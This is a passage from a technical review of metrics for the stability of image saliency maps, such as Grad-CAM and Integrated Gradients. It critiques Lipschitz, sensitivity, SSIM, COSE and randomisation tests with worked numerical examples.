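Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps for flower photographs and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k overlap. This is weak support for LENS, because the 70% includes answers from people who found the two maps dissimilar but thought both related to the image, and from people who preferred the map from the altered image.

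Tolerance can also hide movements that matter. If a chest X-ray 40 cm wide is shrunk to 224 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.8 mm. A tolerance of three pixels allows a shift of about 5 mm, half the width of a 10 mm nodule. A tolerance of one Grad-CAM cell allows a shift of 57 mm, enough to move the highlight to a different part of the lung. In the moving-cell example, LENS with a window of one cell gives a perfect score. The tester should therefore base the tolerance on the smallest movement that would mislead the user, and fix it before seeing the scores.

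### Whether SSIM and rank correlation agree

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, tested whether the choice between SSIM and Spearman correlation matters. Their COSE score rewards a method if its maps stay similar when the image changes but the prediction doesn't, and if they change when the model itself changes. They computed it with each measure in turn:

| Method | COSE with SSIM | COSE with Spearman |
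|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.7% | 77.8% |
| BlurIG | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.3% | 59.6% |
| LIME | 60.1% | 66.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| Guided IG | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.6% | 56.4% |

Daroya and colleagues conclude that SSIM and Spearman correlation give very similar results. That is true for five of the seven methods, whose scores differ by less than two points between the measures, and Grad-CAM comes first on both. But Grad-CAM's lead over second place grows from 1.4 points with SSIM to 11 with Spearman, and LIME rises from fourth place to second. A reader who saw only the SSIM scores would consider Grad-CAM nearly equal to BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients.

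SSIM and rank correlation diverge more in the FASS results. On ImageNet, LIME's SSIM was less than half that of Integrated Gradients, but their rank correlations were close. The two measures can rank the same method first but differ in the size of its advantage and the order of the other methods, so neither can replace the other.

### Which measures to report

A stability test needs at least three measures, because the location of the highlight, the ranking of the whole map and the extent of the top region can change separately.

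- For location, centre-of-mass displacement in pixels is easy to interpret if the map has one main region. Earth mover's distance is better if it has several.
- For ranking, Spearman correlation works if the software averages tied ranks. For Grad-CAM, the tester should compute it on the original grid where possible.
- For the top region, IoU or top-k overlap should cover several region sizes, each with its chance level.

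The number of empty maps and the ratio of total strengths complete the report, since these measures don't register a map that fades evenly.

The three results should be reported separately, not combined as in FASS's composite score, because an average can hide which of them changed. When the highlight moves to the neighbouring cell, the displacement is 32 pixels and the rank correlation is −0.02. When the two highlighted cells swap strengths of 1 and 0.85, the displacement is 10 pixels and the rank correlation is 0.999. The top-cell overlap is 0 in both cases, so the overlap alone can't show whether a highlight moved or stayed in place.

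## Scores that summarise stability around an image

A tester who makes 50 altered copies of an image gets 50 comparisons between maps, and usually wants one number for the image. Getting there takes two decisions: whether to divide the change in the map by the change in the image, and whether to keep the largest result or the average. Suppose four noisy copies give these L2 distances from the original:

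| Copy | Change in the image | Change in the map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |

For this image, the local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio, 12. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map, 0.40, and average sensitivity is the mean change, 0.205. All three scores are meant for faint noise, and the ratio in particular misleads when used for brightness changes or shifts. In the formulas below, $e(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $x'$ is an altered copy.

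### The local Lipschitz estimate

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it magnifies the distance between two inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, apply the idea to saliency maps within a small region of size $\epsilon$ around one image:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

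A high value means that the search found at least one nearby image with a disproportionately different map, and a low value means that it found none. Agarwal and colleagues write that the ratio should be close to 1, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value is ideal in itself and use the score only to compare methods. A ratio of 1 has no special meaning because the ratio depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and the maps stay the same, the ratio falls by a factor of 255.

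Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation because every image tried needs a new map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next image to try from the results so far. They allowed 200 tries per image, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution with a formula from game theory. They scored 100 handwritten digits this way but only a few ImageNet photographs. For one photograph, a barely visible change left the probability of "bull mastiff" almost the same (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the gradient map changed markedly.

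On the digits, LIME was the least stable method. This could be because the methods' values differ in size. LIME's shorter search can't be the reason, since fewer tries can only lower the largest ratio found.

### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the denominator and keep the largest change in the map within a radius $r$:

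$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|e(x')-e(x)\|.$$

One reason is that the Lipschitz ratio can be infinite. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a gradient map can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short step. As the step shrinks, the ratio grows without limit, while the change in the map stays finite. Since no step is longer than $r$, max-sensitivity can't exceed $r$ times the true Lipschitz constant of the region.

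In practice, the tester draws random copies of the image within the radius and keeps the largest change in the map. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses 50 copies and a radius of 0.1. With 256 images per dataset, each method needs 12,800 extra maps per dataset. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass per map, but Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would need 50 gradient computations per map, or 640,000 in total.

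If every map has an L2 length of 1, the distance $d$ between two maps gives the same information as their cosine similarity $c$, because $d = \sqrt{2-2c}$. A distance of 0 means identical patterns, 0.5 means a cosine of 0.875, and 1.41 means a cosine of 0. The distance can exceed 1.41 only if the maps contain negative values, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when the maps are exact opposites.

A high max-sensitivity doesn't prove that a map is bad. Yeh and colleagues also measured infidelity, which is how poorly a map predicts the change in the classifier's output when part of the image changes. On ImageNet, a method they designed to minimise infidelity had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33, compared with 1.16 for plain gradients and 0.93 for Integrated Gradients. Its infidelity was 0.04, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for the other two.

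*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines average sensitivity alongside the maximum:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_x}\, \|e(x')-e(x)\|,$$

where $p_x$ is the distribution from which the tester draws the copies. It costs the same for the same number of copies. Subhash and colleagues point out that a few isolated points can determine the maximum even if the map varies smoothly everywhere else, and that random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average.

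### Relative stability

To make attribution methods comparable, Agarwal and colleagues measure the percentage change of each map value. Their three scores divide this change by the change in the image, in a hidden layer of the network, or in the class scores. With the fractions calculated separately for each value,

$$\Delta_e = \left\| \frac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)} \right\|_p,$$

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_e}{\max\left( \left\| \frac{x-x'}{x} \right\|_p,\, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}, \quad \mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_e}{\max\left( \left\| \frac{L(x)-L(x')}{L(x)} \right\|_p,\, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}, \quad \mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_e}{\max\left( \|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\, \epsilon_{\min} \right)}.$$

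Here $L(x)$ is the hidden layer's output, $h(x)$ contains the class scores, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small positive number. Relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS) work with any classifier, but relative representation stability (RRS) requires access to the network's internals. Despite the names, high values mean instability. A high ROS, for instance, means that the map changed a lot relative to the class scores for at least one copy.

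Agarwal and colleagues tested the scores on three tables of data about people, such as credit records, using 100 rows from each table and 50 noisy copies of each row. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average by RRS and ROS. They did not test images. Grad-CAM maps of images contain exact zeros, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ doesn't protect the division by $e(x)$. A program has to add a small constant to $e(x)$, and that constant can then determine the score. If a cell rises from 0 to 0.01, it contributes 10 with a constant of 0.001 and 10,000 with a constant of 0.000001. Black pixels cause the same problem in the denominator of RIS.

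Very steady predictions also inflate ROS. Suppose the relative change in the map is 0.5. If the class scores change by 0.1, ROS is 5, but if they change by only 0.0001, ROS is 5,000, unless $\epsilon_{\min}$ is larger than 0.0001. A map that changes while the output stays the same deserves attention, but the thousandfold increase in ROS here comes from a difference in the class scores that is too small to notice.

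### Why the ratio fails for brightness changes and shifts

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Adding 0.1 to each, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens the image slightly and moves it by an L2 distance of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$. Two non-negative maps of length 1 can be at most 1.41 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio for this change can't exceed about $1.41/38.8 \approx 0.036$, even if the maps highlight completely different places.

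Noise with a total length of 0.1 changes each value by only about 0.00026. That is a fifteenth of one step on a 256-level scale, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file could remove the noise. If the noise moves the map by 0.01, which is a cosine similarity of 0.99995, the ratio is 0.1. This is almost three times the ratio for the brightened image, whose map did not match the original at all, so by this score the nearly unchanged map is much less stable.

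Shifts have the same problem, and the result also depends on the picture. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.1, as in grass or fabric, a one-pixel shift moves the image by about 38.8 although it looks the same. The table gives the highest ratio that non-negative maps of length 1 can reach:

| Change | Distance between images | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a total length of 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
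| One colour value changes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| One-pixel shift, neighbours differ by 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| One-pixel shift, neighbours differ by 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.036 |
| Brightness rises by 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.036 |
| One-pixel shift of a black-and-white pixel checkerboard | 388 | 0.0036 |

When a map fails in the same way under the same shift, the score can be ten times higher on a smooth sky than on grass. If a tester pools noise, brightness changes and shifts and keeps the largest ratio, that ratio will nearly always come from the noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let each value vary by up to 0.1 in their experiments, so for pixel values between 0 and 1 their search region includes the brightness change above. But a search for the largest ratio will not select that change, because much smaller changes can score far higher.

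For shifts and rotations, the numerator is wrong as well, because the formula compares the maps without aligning them. It is better to align the maps, leave out the denominator, and report the distance separately for each type and size of transformation. If a rate is useful, the tester can divide by degrees of rotation or pixels of shift, which don't depend on the image's texture.

### Grad-CAM under increasing image damage

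*Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot, 2022) shows the effect of the denominator in practice. It applies the Lipschitz ratio to Grad-CAM and two related methods on a ResNet50, using 2,000 damaged copies of 50 photographs for each of four kinds of damage: noise, blur, brightness changes and perspective distortion. It describes no alignment of the maps, even for perspective distortion. It treats a flat or falling ratio as correct behaviour and a rising one as a fault in the method.

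But the ratio also falls if the distance between the maps is equally large at every noise level, because the distance between the images keeps growing. In that case, doubling the noise halves the ratio. The table compares such falls with the reported changes for Grad-CAM on images that kept their class. Zhukov and colleagues report only the size of each change, not its direction, but they conclude that the ratio doesn't increase with distortion.

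| Increase in noise strength | Fall if the map distance stays the same | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 | 50% | 36% |
| 50 to 75 | 33% | 30% |
| 75 to 100 | 25% | 14% |
| 100 to 125 | 20% | 17% |
| 125 to 150 | 17% | 15% |
| 150 to 175 | 14% | 8% |
| 175 to 200 | 12.5% | 10% |

Most of the reported fall could therefore come from the division alone. A method whose maps had already changed completely at the lowest noise level would produce the values in the middle column, and it would count as stable under this interpretation.

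Zhukov and colleagues also compared each map with a record of where people looked. For Grad-CAM on images that kept their class, the Pearson correlation between the Lipschitz ratio and the map's correlation with human gaze was 0.55 for noise, 0.48 for blur, 0.23 for perspective distortion and −0.01 for brightness. They conclude that the ratio can stand in for gaze data except under brightness changes. However, a high ratio is supposed to indicate instability, and the positive correlations mean that the ratio tended to be higher when the map agreed better with human gaze. This is probably because the ratio and the agreement with gaze both fall as damage to the image increases.

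### The size of the map's values

The Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity grow in proportion to the map's values, as Kiourti and colleagues' OSR does, so comparing methods requires rescaling their maps. Relative stability avoids this problem but introduces division by small values.

A recent index has the same weakness in a less obvious form. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which has separate components for noise, duplicated features, retraining and change over time. The noise component is

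$$\mathrm{ERI\text{-}S}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta_S(x)}, \qquad \Delta_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\; d\big(e(x),\, e(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is random Gaussian noise and $d$ is a distance between maps. This is average sensitivity, converted so that 1 is the best result and values near 0 are the worst. An average distance of 1 gives an index of 0.5. If the method's values were 100 times smaller, the index would be 0.99 for the same patterns.

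Sengupta and colleagues report an index of 0.992 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an average distance of 0.008. We can't tell whether that is a small change without knowing the typical size of the maps. Integrated Gradients also scores higher than Grad-CAM++ in their vision results (0.94 versus 0.87), but a difference in the maps' scale could explain that too.

The index also depends on the number of values in a map. Sengupta and colleagues' baseline of random explanations had an average distance of 7.1 on recordings of brain activity and 32.6 on data from motion sensors. Two lists of $n$ independent random numbers with a variance of 1 are about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, so random maps with more values get a lower index. Sengupta and colleagues leave CIFAR-10 out of their main table because distances between image maps aren't directly comparable with those for smaller data.

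### Sampled maxima and averages

The maximum over 50 random copies is a lower limit on the true maximum, and it tends to rise as copies are added. If 99% of noisy copies change a map by 0.2 and 1% change it by 1.2, a random sample of 50 will miss the larger change about 60% of the time.

| Copies | Chance of including a severe change | Expected maximum | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
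| 50 | 39% | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 87% | 1.07 | 0.21 |

The maximum more than triples between 10 and 200 copies even though the attribution method is the same, so maxima are comparable only when they come from equal numbers of copies. Even a large sample can miss rare failures that a deliberate search would find.

The average doesn't depend on the number of copies, but the severe changes barely affect it. A method without severe changes would score 0.20 instead of 0.21. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends considering the maximum too, since one large deviation can matter in high-stakes settings. It also helps to report the share of copies whose map changes by more than a fixed amount. With 50 copies of each of 200 images, a 1% failure rate would produce about 100 severe changes.

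Some attribution methods also use random numbers. Two runs of LIME or SmoothGrad on the same image give slightly different maps, and the Lipschitz ratio can inflate this difference because it divides by the distance between the two images being compared, which can be tiny. The tester should use the same random numbers for both maps, or measure how much the map varies between runs on an unchanged image.

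### When the classifier itself varies

Where the class score changes sharply, a correct map may have to change too, which worsens its Lipschitz estimate. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, propose a score that accounts for the classifier's behaviour.

They use each map as the slope of a simple linear model, called a surrogate, that predicts the class score $g$ near the image:

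$$E_x(z) = g(x) + e(x)^\top (z-x).$$

For an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$, they compare the two surrogates' predictions at the midpoint $m$ between them. Local Surrogate Stability (LSS) is the largest disagreement per unit of distance:

$$\mathrm{LSS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| < \epsilon} \frac{|E_x(m) - E_{x'}(m)|}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

For an image with a single pixel and the class score $g(x) = x^2$, the plain gradient is 0 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$, so the Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 2. At the midpoint, $x = 0.5$, the surrogate at 0 predicts a score of 0, and the surrogate at 1 predicts $1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. The predictions agree, so this pair adds nothing to LSS even though the gradient changed. Both predictions miss the true score of 0.25.

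Xu-Darme and colleagues tested both scores on a ResNet50 with 50 photographs and 50 copies of each. They drew some copies at random and made others to lower the class score. They also included two control maps that don't use the classifier: a fixed blob in the centre, and a map that highlights everything except the top-left corner. The table gives the results for both controls and five of the seven real methods, where lower scores are better.

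| Map | Lipschitz, random copies | Lipschitz, lowered class score | LSS, random copies | LSS, lowered class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Plain gradients | 0.64 | 10.51 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 8.99 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 2.99 | 38.77 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.05 | 26.35 | 0.21 | 1.29 |
| Centre blob | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.42 |
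| All but one corner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 3.18 |

Both control maps get a perfect Lipschitz score and a poor LSS. Grad-CAM looks almost perfectly stable on random copies, but its Lipschitz score rises from 0.01 to 1.79 on copies where the class score falls. The test doesn't show how much of that rise is a correct response to the classifier.

LSS can also mislead because it depends on the scale of a map's values. For a map of zeros, each surrogate predicts no change, so LSS equals the change in the class score per unit of distance. The class score probably changes very little on random copies, so an all-zero map would do well on them. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad got the same average of 0.59 on the other copies, with the same standard deviation of 0.69, as one would expect if their values were too small to affect the predictions. Dividing the centre blob's values by a large enough number would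 give the blob about the same score. Grad-CAM values also aren't meant as slopes, so they are a poor basis for a linear prediction of the class score.

LSS is closer to a test of faithfulness, since it measures whether the maps account for changes in the class score. It ranked the seven real methods in the same order as a faithfulness measure that checks the surrogate's predictions directly. The Lipschitz estimate had a rank correlation of 0.82 with LSS but only 0.04 with the deletion test. Seven methods are too few to make such correlations precise, but the measures don't all agree on the best method. SmoothGrad was the most stable method in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, yet here its Lipschitz score is more than four times that of plain gradients. Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged only 10 noisy copies for each SmoothGrad map, so random variation between runs may account for part of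 the difference.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* found low correlations between most of its metrics, including max-sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that sensitivity correlates only weakly with their equivariance score. For example, a saliency map that always shows the same blob in the centre has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0 but scores badly on equivariance, because the blob doesn't move when the image shifts.

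## Maps that are stable but say little about the classifier

An attribution method can get a perfect stability score without using the classifier, as the fixed centre blob does under noise and brightness changes. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, noted this weakness in the local Lipschitz estimate. They were writing about counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, but their point also applies to saliency maps. A method that gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable, however wrong that explanation is.

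The blob scores badly when the image shifts, but an edge map doesn't. A simple edge detector takes the difference between neighbouring pixels, so the row 0.2 0.2 0.7 0.7 gives 0 0.5 0. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves these differences unchanged, and shifting the row shifts them by the same distance. An edge map therefore behaves correctly under brightness changes and shifts, and it often looks plausible because objects have outlines. But it is the same whether the class is "cat" or "dog" and whether or not the network has been trained.

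### Maps from classifiers that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether real attribution methods come close to this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, working back from the output layers to the input. After each step, they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original. By the last step the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that still looks the same can't be explaining what it learned. They ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and also on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. In a second version, they randomised only one layer at a time.

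- Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, however much of the network was random.
- Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly, so both passed.
- Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradients gave a mixed result. Their signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps.

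For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or entirely random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do well on other quality measures despite failing this test.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, which left it no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps from this network differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

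Convolution can produce outlines in a saliency map without any training. For example, a network might have one filter, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, and an output that adds up the positive results. For the row 0 0 0 1 1 1, the filter gives 0 0 1 1 0 0, and the gradient of the output with respect to the six pixels is 0 −1 −1 1 1 0. The gradient map marks the edge although the network has learned nothing. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also give black pixels a value of zero, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random.

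### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why Guided Backpropagation depends so little on the classifier. They started with a small network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and random output weights. For each small patch of the image, the method does three things:

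1. It keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch.
2. Of these, it keeps only the filters with a positive weight for the class.
3. It adds up the remaining filters, each multiplied by its weight.

Random filters point in all directions, but the ones that respond positively all lean towards the patch. Take a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), and eight filters of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle. The three that respond positively are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). With equal weights they add up to (2.4, 0), which is a brighter copy of the patch. With enough filters, this happens for every patch and every class, so the map $s_k$ for class $k$ approximates the image itself:

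$$s_k(x) \approx x.$$

The plain gradient skips the second step. Positive and negative weights then cancel each other, and only noise remains.

For 3×3 filters on a colour image, about 1,000 filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Small filters are essential. In a convolutional network, 64 filters were enough for Nie and colleagues, but they could not get a comparable picture from 70,000 units in a network where every unit takes the whole image as input.

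In a trained network, the first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map and it looks more like an edge map. The choice of class still has little effect. In VGG16, the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution, so Nie and colleagues treat the maps for those units as nearly identical. They base this approximation on inspecting a few units, but their experiments support it. They compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and plain gradient maps differed much more than Guided Backpropagation maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

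A method that redraws the image's edges should score well under geometric changes and poorly on tests that remove the pixels the method ranks highest. Tětková and Hansen found this pattern for Guided Backpropagation.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Daroya and colleagues question whether anyone can reliably predict how an explanation should change when a researcher overwrites part of a network by hand. They prefer to compare maps from checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during normal training. One reply is that the full test needs no detailed prediction, because the map of a completely random network shouldn't match the map of a trained one.

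The objection is stronger when only one layer is random, because much of the trained network still works. Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, randomised the final block of layers, and the rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to −0.02. When they randomised a single earlier block instead, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.27. They consider this normal, since Grad-CAM reads the last block and earlier blocks affect it only through the feature maps they pass on.

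Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that even an untrained network's architecture produces useful representations of an image, and a map can reflect these. They conclude that such a map is suitable only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, which excludes debugging a trained classifier.

The test's outcome can also depend on the similarity measure, as the mixed result for Integrated Gradients shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to a new method and found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. Scores for unrelated maps provide a useful baseline. Karimov and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.01 from random-versus-random comparisons, so their −0.02 means that no agreement was left.

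Randomisation tests can rule out a saliency method, but passing them doesn't show that the method is faithful, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would pass every test.

### What Grad-CAM's coarse grid adds to its score

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests, so its maps depend on what the network learned, but their high stability may come partly from their low resolution. Suppose a full-resolution map combines a pattern that is constant within each 32×32 block with speckle that has nine times the pattern's variance. If the speckle changes completely whenever the image changes slightly, the maps from before and after a change have a Pearson correlation of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Averaging each block's 1,024 pixels divides the speckle's variance by 1,024 and raises the correlation to 0.99, although the classifier and the pattern are the same. The gain would be smaller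 in practice because real speckle is not fully independent from pixel to pixel.

Stretching the map back to the size of the image raises some scores further. If two 7×7 maps each have one bright cell, and the two cells are far apart and away from the border, the maps have an SSIM of about 0.8 after interpolation to 224×224 pixels, because most of the windows that SSIM compares are blank in both. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows a sign of this. In its tests of Inception v3 with randomised weights, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least by SSIM, next to Guided Backpropagation's, even though the paper concludes that Grad-CAM passed. The paper reports that SSIM is near zero for random maps, but those maps were speckled, so this doesn't show what two unrelated smooth maps would score.

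Grad-CAM's stability, including its lead in FASS, has two possible explanations, and the stability score is equally high under both. The speckle in finer maps may be irrelevant, in which case the coarse grid removes it while keeping the regions that matter. Or the classifier may rely on details smaller than a grid cell, so that the grid hides changes in them. The stable part of the map may then reflect something largely unrelated to the classifier, such as the tendency of photographs to have their subject in the middle.

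Three further measurements would help to tell them apart:

- Average the maps from every method over the same 7×7 grid and score them again. If Integrated Gradients catches up with Grad-CAM, the lead came from resolution.
- Blank out each quarter of the most important cell in turn and record how far the class score falls. If one quarter accounts for most of the fall, and a small change to the image makes a different quarter the important one, the grid is hiding a real change.
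- Remove whole blocks in the order given by the map, and compare the fall in the class score with the fall for a random map on the same grid. If Grad-CAM does no better than the random map, its stable pattern isn't a useful guide to what the classifier relies on.

### Stability and faithfulness in malware images

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, compared eight ways of turning malicious computer programs into images, and report that ranking them by stability gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by faithfulness. They trained a separate MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on each kind of image to recognise 17 malware families. To measure stability, they added faint noise (standard deviation 5 on a scale from 0 to 255) to 50 images of each kind, five times each, and compared the Grad-CAM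 maps. To measure faithfulness, they used 200 images of each kind and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

| Image type | Accuracy | Faithfulness (rank) | Stability, rank correlation (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram Polar | 0.609 | 0.229 (1) | 0.687 (7) |
| Entropy Hilbert | 0.688 | 0.121 (2) | 0.818 (6) |
| Byteclass | 0.536 | 0.118 (3) | 0.944 (1) |
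| Bigram Cartesian | 0.601 | 0.106 (4) | 0.835 (5) |
| HIT | 0.532 | 0.095 (5) | 0.889 (4) |
| Spiral | 0.489 | 0.081 (6) | 0.547 (8) |
| Grayscale | 0.592 | 0.056 (7) | 0.934 (2) |
| Byteclass Hilbert | 0.433 | 0.053 (8) | 0.917 (3) |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.33, which is too weak to call the rankings "nearly opposite". It ranges from −0.24 to −0.43 across the four stability measures, and with only eight image types, values of this size could easily be due to chance. Byteclass is near the top of both rankings, and Spiral is near the bottom of both.

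Grayscale and Byteclass Hilbert had the least concentrated maps, with about 44% of the total importance in the top fifth of the pixels. These maps were also the least faithful and among the most stable. This may be because a map that spreads importance widely is hard to disturb but gives little guidance about which pixels matter.

The study compares image types, not attribution methods, and each image type has its own network. The networks' accuracy ranges from 43% to 69%, and a network that gives the true family a low probability can't have a high faithfulness score. Bhavikatti and Stamp made every map for the true family, so many maps explain a class that the network didn't predict. The same noise may also affect an image of raw bytes differently from an image of byte-pair frequencies. The results show that high stability and low faithfulness can occur together, but they don't establish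 a general trade-off.

### Scores that also require the map to change

One response to uninformative maps is to require the map to change when the prediction or the classifier does. The COSE score does this with two averages. Consistency is the average SSIM between aligned maps when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because the test used an earlier checkpoint of the network. COSE is their harmonic mean:

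$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%.$$

A map that never changes has a sensitivity of 0 and therefore a COSE of 0, however consistent it is. An edge map scores nearly as low, because switching checkpoints doesn't affect it.

Across eight models and five datasets, Daroya and colleagues found that the leading method, Grad-CAM, produced maps that varied little when the classes were very similar, such as bird species. On one bird photograph, it kept highlighting the chest. All seven methods scored higher on average for vision transformers than for convolutional networks.

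A method that never uses the classifier can score 50% on COSE. Suppose it adds fresh noise to an edge map, so that any two of its maps for the same picture have an SSIM of 0.5. Consistency and sensitivity are then both 0.5, and COSE is 50%. Whenever the average similarity $s$ is the same whether or not the prediction changes, COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is at most 50%. The useful range therefore starts at about 50%, not 0. The seven published averages run from 54.6% to 64.7%, so some of these methods score only slightly higher than a map that ignores the classifier can.

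Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, multiply two similar quantities. They divide the image into segments of similar pixels and rank the segments by their average importance, once for the original image and once for the damaged one. They compare the rankings with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}, \qquad p = 0.9,$$

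where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ segments in each ranking. Swapping the first two segments lowers RBO by 0.1, while swapping the tenth and eleventh lowers it by only 0.004.

Consistency is the median RBO over images whose predicted class stays the same. To measure responsiveness, Sarkar and colleagues train a simple classifier to detect from the RBO alone whether the predicted class changed, and take the area under its ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the simple classifier ranks a randomly chosen image whose predicted class changed above one whose predicted class didn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

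The experiments covered six methods on four networks, with five datasets and eight kinds of image damage, including blur, compression and deliberate attacks. HiResCAM and XGradCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that weight the feature maps differently. The table gives the range of each method's scores over all 160 combinations of network, dataset and damage. The last row is calculated for a fixed blob.

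| Method | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.410–0.481 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364–0.432 |
| HiResCAM | 0.332–0.384 |
| XGradCAM | 0.224–0.269 |
| AblationCAM | 0.203–0.259 |
| EigenCAM | 0.211–0.244 |
| Centred blob (calculated) | 0.500 |

The blob ranks the segments the same way before and after any damage, so its consistency is 1. Its RBO never varies and so can't be used to tell whether the class changed, which makes its responsiveness 0.5. The product is 0.5, higher than all 960 scores in the study's main results. It is also higher than the 0.49 that a method would get by scoring 0.7 on both parts.

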